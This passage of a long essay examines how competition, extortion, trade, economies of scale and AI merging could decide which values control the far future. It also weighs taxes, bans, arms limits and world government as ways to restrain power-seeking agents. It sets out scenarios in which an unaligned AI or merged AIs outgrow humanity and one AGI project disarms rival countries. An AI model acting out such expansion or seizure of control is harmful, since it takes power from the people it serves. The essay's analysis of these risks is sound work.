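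DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied when agents would want to sign such agreements. They found that under mild conditions on what the agents believe about each other, each prefers to be willing to renegotiate. Each is then sure of at least the lowest payoff it could get in any outcome that wastes nothing. In the earlier bargain, that guarantee would protect the orchestra lovers from the −1 they would get if bargaining failed. They could still end up with nothing, because giving the statue builders the whole world wastes nothing.

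Such agreements can also encourage higher demands, because an agent that expects only a simulated war has less reason to be modest. Its rival may refuse to sign for that reason. The two sides might also prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on randomly generated games and found that allowing payments made improvements much more common but tended to make it harder to agree on which one to use.

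AI developers could rule out these agreements by accident. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines a developer that tries to keep its AI's values intact by forbidding the AI to change them without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, nobody could approve a change, so the surviving AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. Its values would be more exposed to threats as a result.

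### Who can afford to make threats?

Orchestra lovers can be extorters too. They could threaten to demolish the statue builders' statues, which would cause no suffering if nobody was nearby. But if someone who hates suffering threatened to create it, carrying out the threat would hurt her as well. In the formula, her concern raises c when she makes such a threat and raises h when she receives one. Someone with a side constraint against harming innocent people might not make such threats at all.

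Even an unscrupulous extorter has to pay when victims refuse, at least if he wants people to believe his next threat. Let s be the fraction of victims who give in, and B what he gains from each of them. Extortion then pays only if

s × B > (1 − s) × c, which means s > c / (B + c)

Alice gains $1,000 when a victim pays and loses $500 when she presses the button, so she profits only if more than a third of her victims pay. If most people refused, extorters like her would gradually lose their wealth. Each refusal costs the victim $10,000, though, and mainly benefits the people Alice would have threatened next. A victim who is known to refuse avoids this loss, because Alice will choose someone else.

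This kind of selection can't work against Christiano's extorters. They need only a 2 percent chance of success, and if they carry out their threat, there is no next victim. But if they succeed, they own half the world and have much more to lose, so another group that owns 1 percent could make the same threat against them. After many rounds, the agents with the most resources would probably be those that others can't easily hurt or that everyone expects not to give in.

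## Values about the whole world, and the advantage of size

Someone who hates suffering is easy to extort because she cares about what happens on land that isn't hers. Even if nobody threatens her, she can keep her whole share of the world's resources and still not get what she wants.

### What is 99 percent of the world worth?

The strategy-stealing argument works best for values that are linear and separable. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, calls a view separable if each parcel of the world's resources adds to the total value independently of the others. If the view is also linear, twice as many well-used parcels are worth twice as much. Someone who wants as many happy people as possible on her own land has such values, so 99 percent of the world's resources would get her 99 percent of what she could have had with all of them.

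Other values give different results. Suppose the remaining 1 percent belongs to an enemy who uses it in whatever way she likes least:

| What the owner of 99 percent wants | How much of it she gets |
| --- | --- |
| Happy people on her own land | 99 percent |
| No suffering anywhere | None |
| One performance of a great symphony | All |
| A pleasant life for a few billion people | Nearly all, or nearly none |
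| Everyone in the world living by one creed | None |

A milder version of the second wish is for as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. If the misery made with a unit of resources is k times as bad as the happiness she could make with it is good, the world is worth 0.99 − 0.01k to her. This value is zero when k is 99. When k is 1,000, the world is about nine times as bad as a perfect world would be good.

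The symphony lover needs far less than 99 percent. She only has to protect the orchestra until it has played, because nobody can undo the performance.

When a small share of the world's resources is enough to nearly satisfy someone's values, the result depends on how she counts bad things. Suppose the value of using a fraction x of the world well is 1 − e^(−1000x), so that half a percent of resources achieves more than 99 percent of what is possible. If she subtracts the enemy's 1 percent from her own 99 percent before applying the formula, she still gets almost everything. If she instead applies the formula to the good and the bad separately and then subtracts, the total is close to zero, because the enemy's 1 percent is enough to bring the bad close to its maximum too. With this method, even 0.07 percent in hostile hands would take away half the value. Forethought considers separate counting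 more natural.

Few values may be this easy to satisfy. Someone might value each addition of happiness less only as the total in the universe grows. If there is a lot of life elsewhere, anything our descendants add is a small change to a huge total, so each addition would matter to her about as much as the last. She would then behave as if her values were linear.

The believer in one creed might settle for converting as many people as possible. But the enemy could fill his 1 percent with minds that use few resources. If each of her people uses a thousand times as much as each of his, her followers make up only 9 percent of the population.

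So far nobody's share has changed. But an owner who cares about the other 1 percent of the land has something extra to spend money on, such as watching it or paying its owner to behave. If she pays every year, she falls behind rivals who care only about their own land. Buying the 1 percent outright would be cheaper, since she would then own it, but an enemy may refuse to sell.

### When owners care about each other's shares

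Taylor's theorem, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, doesn't cover these problems. It gives the majority whatever its opponents don't get, which works because the shares always add up to 1. But the amounts by which people's values are satisfied don't have to add up to a fixed total. For example, a torturer with 1 percent of the world may set back the majority's values by more than he advances his own.

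Caring about others doesn't always matter, though. Suppose an owner with share s also gives weight a to everyone else's share. Her payoff is

s + a(1 − s) = a + (1 − a)s

As long as a is below 1, she ranks outcomes exactly as a selfish owner would, even if a is negative, which would make her spiteful. Because the total is fixed, everyone else can have more only if she has less, so neither general goodwill nor general spite changes her ranking.

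Spite and generosity can affect an owner's share when the total can change. Say two owners have 100 units each, and one can spend 10 to destroy 30 of the other's. A spiteful owner would do it, and his share would rise from 50 to 56 percent. An owner who cares only about her own holdings would not, because she would lose 10. If she could instead spend 10 to give the other owner 30, a generous owner might do that, and her share would fall to 41 percent. So competition can favour spite over generosity, at least when destruction takes few resources and nobody returns favours. If destroying one unit takes ten, acting on spite lowers the owner's share.

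Owners can also care about some people's shares and not others'. A music lover may not mind losing everything to another music lover, but she would mind losing it to a statue builder, because she cares about the total share held by music lovers. Her payoff then changes when the other music lover and the statue builder swap places, so the game lacks the symmetry the theorem requires.

### Relying on other people's money

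A small example shows that benefiting from the same concerts can strengthen music lovers against statue builders who each want a private statue, even though it also gives each music lover a reason to let the others pay.

Ten music lovers have a fortune of 1 each. Each divides it between concerts this year, which they all enjoy, and a private investment. If she gives g and the total given is G, her satisfaction is

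ln(1 − g) + ln G

She gives until one more unit would be worth as much in her investment as in concerts, which happens when G = 1 − g. With n identical givers, G is n × g, so

g = 1 / (n + 1)

A private rival, who enjoys only the concerts she pays for, is the case n = 1. She gives half her fortune and invests the other half. Without an agreement, each of the ten gives one-eleventh and invests the other 91 percent, though they would all prefer an agreement to give half each. They still hear more music than a private rival does, because each of them hears the concerts that all ten pay for.

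Now let the shared good lie in the far future, for example a galaxy full of happy people, while the private good is comfort today. The formula is the same, but g is now what each person saves:

| | Wealth invested, if they share a present good | Wealth invested, if they share a future good |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private rivals | 50% | 50% |
| Ten sharers acting separately | 91% | 9% |
| Ten sharers with a binding agreement | 50% | 50% |

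In the last column, the ten sharers together save less than one person's fortune, and so would a thousand of them. A man who wants a private dynasty saves half his fortune because he can't rely on anyone else to save for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) suggests that impartial altruists may come to own more of the world because they save more, and perhaps have more children. This is plausible if they want almost nothing for themselves. If all ten sharers cared only about the galaxy, they would agree completely about how to use their money, and none would hold back. But sharing a goal could be a serious disadvantage for people who care a little about the distant future and a lot about their own comfort.

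### Something everyone wants a little

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) examines what happens when owners finally spend their wealth. In its example, people like ordinary goods but soon have enough of them. They also want simulated copies of themselves, without limit, and everyone slightly values some shared good, such as new civilisations of flourishing people. Each person values a dollar spent on copies of himself 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. With $100 trillion to spend, the results are:

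| Who owns the money | Ordinary goods | Copies of the owners | Shared good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people, acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

If everyone agrees to match each dollar, a person who gives one dollar gets $10 billion of the shared good, which is enough to outweigh his preference for copies of himself. Almost all resources can therefore go to a value that everyone ranks last, without its holders winning any competition.

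This result depends on people's preferences. Some people may spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind of good whatever it costs, so a cheaper shared good wouldn't change how they divide their spending.

Everyone would also prefer that the others pay. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI could solve this with voluntary contracts, but found the problem surprisingly hard. Someone could even alter his own mind so that he no longer valued the shared good, and then honestly refuse to contribute. If people pay while their fortunes are still growing, those who stop caring will outgrow those who don't, which is selection on a final value. A tax that takes the same fraction from everyone avoids this. (A stranger remedy is for each owner to treat her choice as evidence of what countless similar minds elsewhere in the universe will choose. She can't then expect the others to pay while she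 keeps her money.)

### Trade between values

People who don't share a goal can still trade. A millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can buy most of them, even though he owns very little of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have his money.

Forethought imagines a deal of this kind on a much larger scale. One group wants a pleasant society of a familiar sort, and the other wants as much happiness as possible. The first takes the Milky Way, and the second takes the roughly 20 billion other galaxies within reach. If each group began with half of everything, the first group's share falls to about one 20-billionth. This looks like near-extinction in the share equation, but both groups get almost everything they wanted.

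Trade could also speed up selection for patience. An owner who wants benefits soon might sell his claim to distant galaxies today instead of running down his fortune over centuries. He would willingly give up all his influence over the far future at once.

Two groups can also look for a way to use resources that satisfies both. If one cares about bliss and the other about wisdom, they might create people who are both very blissful and very wise. But the gains are limited when both values are linear. Two groups with a galaxy each can at best double what they get, by using both galaxies in a way that is nearly ideal for both. To gain a hundredfold, a hundred groups would have to find a use that is nearly ideal for all of them, and such a use probably doesn't exist. Forethought adds that similar values can be the hardest to combine. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different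 gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

A settlement may also be easier to reach early, while people are still fairly poor. They might then accept a comfortable life and leave the galaxies to others. Once they are immensely rich, their remaining wants may be insatiable, and a small share of resources would no longer be enough.

A majority could also ban something that a minority values enormously, or a few people could hold all the power, leaving nobody to bargain for most values. Threats could destroy much of the gain too. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a reply to this line of work, is more confident in existing institutions, arguing that in the far future markets will still allocate goods efficiently and democracies can still supply public goods and accommodate reasonable disagreement. For a minority with unusual values, a lot depends on whether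 a majority can vote away its property rights.

### Do bigger owners grow faster?

The five-premise argument also assumes that returns don't depend on size. This is roughly true of large firms in today's economy. They spread fixed costs over more sales, but office politics, hidden information and managers who pursue their own careers offset that advantage. These problems grow faster than the number of employees, so firms eventually stop growing.

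*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do practically all the mental work people do, would remove the second effect. If all the workers are copies of one AI loyal to the chief executive, they have no careers to protect and can tell each other what they know. Monopolies in different industries could merge and charge each other only what their products cost to make. Dai sees no efficiency reason to stop before one AI runs the whole economy. He expects some countries to notice this, put everything they own under a single AI and outcompete the rest.

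Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, found the argument compelling for companies but had some doubts. In his experience, the problem in large firms was that the firm's plan was too big and complicated for people to understand, not that they were disloyal. Dai replied that a firm with loyal employees could run its divisions almost as separate companies and coordinate them only where it helped. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger problem. Shah also expected the law to keep preventing mergers. Dai thought countries would drop such laws once they became a handicap, though he acknowledged that voters' fear of concentrated power might preserve them in some places.

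They disagreed most about countries. Shah asked what less efficient countries would lose, since nothing makes them vanish. Dai answered that they would fall behind in resources and bargaining power until their opinions hardly affected the future. Shah objected that governments would then have to foresee this and act on it, because no process like natural selection would do it for them. That objection seems too strong, because if even one country centralised its economy for some unrelated reason and grew faster as a result, its share would rise whether or not anyone understood why. But Dai cautioned that similar theoretical arguments once led many intellectuals to expect Soviet planning to outperform markets.

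### Merging

Separate AIs might also combine. Christiano listed this as one way his assumption could fail, since agents with explicit goals may be able to merge more easily than humans. Two AIs that can write down what they want could build a joint successor and check its code before handing over their resources. People can't write down their values or inspect each other's minds, so they rely on contracts, marriages and treaties.

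AIs that build a joint successor need to specify its goal carefully. Suppose an orchestra AI contributes 60 percent of the resources and a statue AI contributes 40 percent. They might tell the successor to maximise 0.6 times the number of orchestras plus 0.4 times the number of statues. If an orchestra and a statue required the same resources, the successor would build only orchestras. The statue AI would do better to insist on a rule that reserves 40 percent of resources for statues, or on a lottery that gives it a 40 percent chance of getting everything.

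Suppose, for illustration, that an owner's wealth grows one percentage point a year faster for every doubling of its size. If two owners start with 60 and 40 percent of their combined wealth, the larger has about 85 percent after a century and 99.9 percent after two. The result would be the same if they had swapped values at the start. The advantage comes from size, so competition isn't selecting for either owner's values, even though the smaller owner's values nearly disappear.

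The distinction is less clear when values affect who can grow large. Say 990 people each own 0.1 percent of the world, and ten AIs, each with 0.1 percent, merge into one. At the same rate, the merged AI would own as much as all the people together after about 76 years. People could prevent this without all uniting. If they could combine ten at a time, they would form 99 groups as large as the merged AI, which would then have no advantage over them. Taylor noted that her majority needs no more coordination than its opponents have, because each of its groups acts independently.

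Dai's scheme also works with AIs that have no written goals, as long as they are all loyal to the same person. It doesn't favour orchestras over statues, but it does favour people who are willing to give or take orders over those who want power widely shared for its own sake. An owner who wants that can't copy the scheme without giving up what she is trying to protect. Other people could also lose the goods they all slightly value under the scheme. When one person owns everything in Forethought's example, he spends all but $400 on copies of himself.

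## Stopping a competitor instead of copying it

Someone who wants power to stay widely shared may not need to copy a country that puts its whole economy under one AI. If enough people agree with her, they may be able to forbid the arrangement instead. Christiano ends his 2019 essay by doubting that a large coalition of humans would have to rely on strategy-stealing alone, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something bad. In the discussion that followed, Dai said that if copying turns out to be too hard, people could instead gain a big enough lead to prevent unaligned AIs from arising, or get the world's governments to prevent it together. Stopping a minority usually takes force, since a minority that is winning because of its values has no reason to agree to stop.

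### How early a majority has to act

Majorities have stopped competitors by force before. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe. The crusaders won because they were stronger and willing to kill, whether or not they were right about religion.

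A majority can't always stop a rival, even when it has more resources. If destroying one unit of a rival's resources takes ten units of one's own, a majority can defeat only a rival that owns less than one-eleventh of everything. The paperclip AI starts with 1 percent of the world's wealth and grows at 30 percent a year, while everyone else grows at 3 percent. Destroying it at the start would use up 10 percent of the world's wealth. After eight and a half years, even everything the majority owned wouldn't be enough. The defence dominance that protects Eudaimonians from Locusts can therefore also protect Locusts if the majority notices them late.

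### Taxing away an advantage

A government could instead let the rival keep growing and tax away its lead. By the share equation, a group's share grows at the rate g − ḡ. If the government takes a fraction τ of the group's wealth each year and gives it to everyone else, the average ḡ doesn't change, and the group's share grows at

g − τ − ḡ

This is zero when τ = g − ḡ. If the rival has a share s and grows faster than everyone else by d, the average is s × d above the others' rate, so the levy that holds shares constant is

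τ = (1 − s) × d

If the government destroyed the money instead of handing it out, it would have to take the full d. For the paperclip AI, d is 27 percentage points:

| Start of the levy | AI's share of all wealth | Yearly levy on the AI's wealth | Yearly revenue as a part of all wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 1% | 26.7% | 0.3% |
| After 9 years | 10% | 24.3% | 2.4% |
| After 17 years | 50% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
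| After 25 years | 90% | 2.7% | 2.4% |

The levy rate falls over time, but by the last row the AI is nine times as rich as everyone else together and can probably refuse to pay. The levy also only holds shares where they are when it begins. And collectors have to find nearly all of the AI's wealth. If the AI hides a tenth of what it owns at the start, the hidden part alone will match everyone else's wealth in about 26 years.

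Christiano suggested that a majority could tax savers to recover what it loses through impatience. A tax could also offset the growth that careless owners gain by not checking their successors. But tax collectors can observe people's wealth, not their values. A fortune may grow quickly because its owner cheats or because they invented a better engine. If the government takes every gain above the average, nobody profits from inventing anything. And if a rival's advantage comes from fraud, a tax lets the fraud continue, and an honest person may not want to live on the proceeds.

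### Forbidding agents, journeys and weapons

When people have scruples about copying a competitor's methods, banning those methods suits them better. Christiano thought that strong preferences about how one acquires resources probably break his strategy-stealing assumption "unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous". Courts do a milder version of this to fraudsters. They need to catch only enough of them to make fraud unprofitable, and they can start at any time before the fraudsters control the courts.

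A ban on creating Locusts has to come much earlier. In the Forethought podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, Carlsmith says that people must either prevent such values from arising or keep their holders too weak to outgrow everyone else. Agreeing on this is easier before any Locusts exist to object. But somebody then has to inspect everyone who could build one. If a thousand groups could, inspectors would have to reduce each group's yearly chance of doing so to about 1 in 10 million to have a 90 percent chance that none does in a thousand years. It is hard to imagine inspectors that reliable. More failures would be tolerable if the majority also watched for Locusts that slipped through and stopped them while they were small. The majority would still have to decide how much love of growth is too much, since Carlsmith expects a spectrum of values rather than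 a clear line.

Limits on settling space address the burning of resources and the advantage of haste. They have to be in place before the first launch, which could follow soon after advanced AI. MacAskill estimates in his Forethought essay that minutes or hours of the sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all other galaxies at close to the speed of light. Little is lost if everyone waits, but a single party that breaks the limits could take almost everything. One speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* suggests that humanity should learn to garden what it has before buying more land, then realises that this would itself require a "global gardener", because whoever gets to new land first has an advantage.

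Somebody also has to decide who eventually gets the stars. Giving them to whoever claims them first favours the most powerful party when settlement begins, and an auction favours the richest. An official procedure might be fairer, but the people who design it could make mistakes that last as long as the settlements.

One country might try to control access to space by itself. In a podcast episode that Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter announced in November 2026, the guests discuss why SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to lock out its rivals. Rivals might respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers, or strikes on launch sites. A limit that one competitor enforces for its own benefit is also a way of winning the race, so excluded countries have good reason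 to resist it.

Arms limits address extortion and spare people from having to match a Locust's weapons. The limits have to start before anyone owns a weapon that could destroy most of what others value, because its owner could threaten the inspectors too. Inspection is also harder than for a tax, because missing one doomsday device may mean losing everything, while missing one factory loses only a little revenue.

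### One authority at the top

A "singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or even a moral code so widely shared that people reliably enforce it. It must be able to solve major global coordination problems and prevent threats to its own existence. A singleton could collect levies and enforce all of these bans. It could also stop people who are neither patient nor honest from taking over, even though it could not make people patient or honest.

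Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative research note, describes how a singleton might arise without anyone setting out to create one. The first project to build AGI might use it to develop far more capable AI very quickly. The project could then automate the economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building similar AI. This scenario depends on AI progress being very fast and concentrated, which Forethought considers possible but uncertain.

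If it happens, Forethought would prefer several democratic governments to run the project, under a temporary agreement that they must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, began this way. Forethought sees much less to gain from including every country. Going from one dictator to a hundred million people multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while extending the project to the whole world multiplies that number by less than a hundred. This is a good argument against dictatorship but a weaker one for including only democracies, because people in a few similar countries may share moral blind spots.

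*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) points out that delay also has a drawback, because some deals are like insurance and work only while nobody knows who will need them. Two countries that are equally likely to win a race might each promise the loser a third of the galaxies, but once one has won, it has little reason to offer anything. So it may be best to agree early on what the loser keeps and leave most other questions open.

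### How much restraint?

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where Locusts are concerned, despite the many risks. He finds this disturbing and compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

The oldest worry is that a world government would become a global tyranny, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces to Kant. An essay for the Cato Institute gives the same warning, though its author supports free trade and open borders and considers nationalism one of the great evils of the modern world. MacAskill adds that people who seek such power are more likely than others to be sadists or psychopaths. With advanced technology, they could also design citizens who want to obey, so they wouldn't need secret police.

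A world order could also stagnate without being cruel. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a generation may end it by designing successors who share its opinions. Carlsmith wants people to keep learning, including uncomfortable things, rather than preserve today's morality, which he considers incoherent, or even today's human biology. He thinks this learning has so far depended partly on competition.

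The authority may also be solving the wrong problem. By Greenblatt's estimate, letting Locusts compete freely would lose about 20 percent of the future's value. If so, an authority that stopped them completely would be worth having only if the chance of its wasting everything itself was below 20 percent. Someone who expected Locusts to destroy 60 percent of the value could accept a much more dangerous authority. (Greenblatt would still want serious precautions for as long as nobody is sure that defence is dominant.)

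### The case for letting competition continue

Hanson expects the world to try a world government fairly soon, and expects the attempt to end badly, with many people vowing "never again". He thinks whether a world government's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks depends on how serious and frequent global coordination problems are and on how much better people get at running very large organisations. He advises even supporters of world government to improve methods of governance first, because a later, better attempt would be more likely to last.

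In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson proposes judging governance by three criteria: preference, effectiveness and adaptiveness. He also notes that governments have usually faced competition from other governments, which a world government would not. It might give its citizens what they want efficiently but adapt badly, because no better-run neighbour could embarrass or replace it.

Other people trust competition because it produced everything they now value. In the Forethought interview, Carlsmith answers with an analogy. Small fish produce a middle-sized fish, which could then produce a big fish that would eat it. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process went this far and still want it to stop. He adds that markets already depend on limits, such as those on violence, and that markets serve people only in proportion to their wealth.

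Carlsmith questions the hope that whoever wins will be clever enough to discover what is really good and will then do it. He thinks that even if there are moral truths to discover, enough competition could leave minds that know what is good but aren't moved by it, as long as caring about it is even a slight disadvantage. His argument is weaker if the competition ends early, while the winners still care.

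A middle course may be to keep a few competitors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* describes a talk in which Liam Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that competition between states can preserve their citizens' welfare under certain conditions, such as when there are only two states. Each government would then still face some outside pressure, though each could also threaten the other.

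### Would the rules last?

Rules must also survive selection. If two countries of equal size share a government with one vote per person, and one country doubles its number of digital citizens every month, that country will have 99.98 percent of the votes after a year. Forethought therefore suggests giving each country a fixed number of votes based on its starting size, but acknowledges that these allocations could eventually become very disproportionate. Making a rule permanent also locks in its authors' mistakes, while allowing changes favors whoever is best at getting the rule changed.

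The government also has to guard against its own officials. A tax collector could take bribes from the AI he is supposed to tax, and a general could keep the weapons he confiscates. One remedy is to give enforcement to an AI whose only goal is to uphold the constitution, and to store copies of the original AI to check its successors. But the constitution would then depend on that AI being aligned, and a flaw in it could be permanent.

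A government could try to secure its survival for a million years in stages. MacAskill imagines leaders who secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such steps cover more than a million years. If each step has a 99 percent chance of success, the government has an 84 percent chance of lasting that long, but if each has a 90 percent chance, that falls to 17 percent. A government whose chance of surviving each decade stayed at 99 percent would have almost no chance of lasting a million years. The same process works for tyrants, so people who build a protective order have to worry about who will be in charge at the second or third step.

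Carlsmith doubts that anyone could make commitments this stable, especially before technology stops changing. Some pessimists believe that competition arises at every level of society, between cells, habits, firms and ideas, so that only a "fractal totalitarianism" could end it. Carlsmith thinks it may be enough to restrict a few dangerous kinds of competition, as governments do now. That seems right for fraud or weapons, but it is less clear for a slight preference for growth, which might reappear inside any organisation that promotes its most ambitious people.

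Outsiders may not accept the rules. Forethought warns that countries left out of a leading AI project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or attack it. It recommends giving these countries large benefits and credible assurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty. A coalition could also overpower a few countries that refuse, much as today's powers try to contain rogue states. But Carlsmith would like any settlement to include as many kinds of agent as possible, even those that others might call Locusts.

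Nobody can negotiate in advance with aliens. A member of Carlsmith's audience asked whether a civilisation that had restrained itself would lose to one that hadn't. Carlsmith agreed that it would lose to fully grown power-maximisers or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them, but he guesses that life is so rare that we will never meet any. MacAskill is less sure. He thinks there is around a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth died out.
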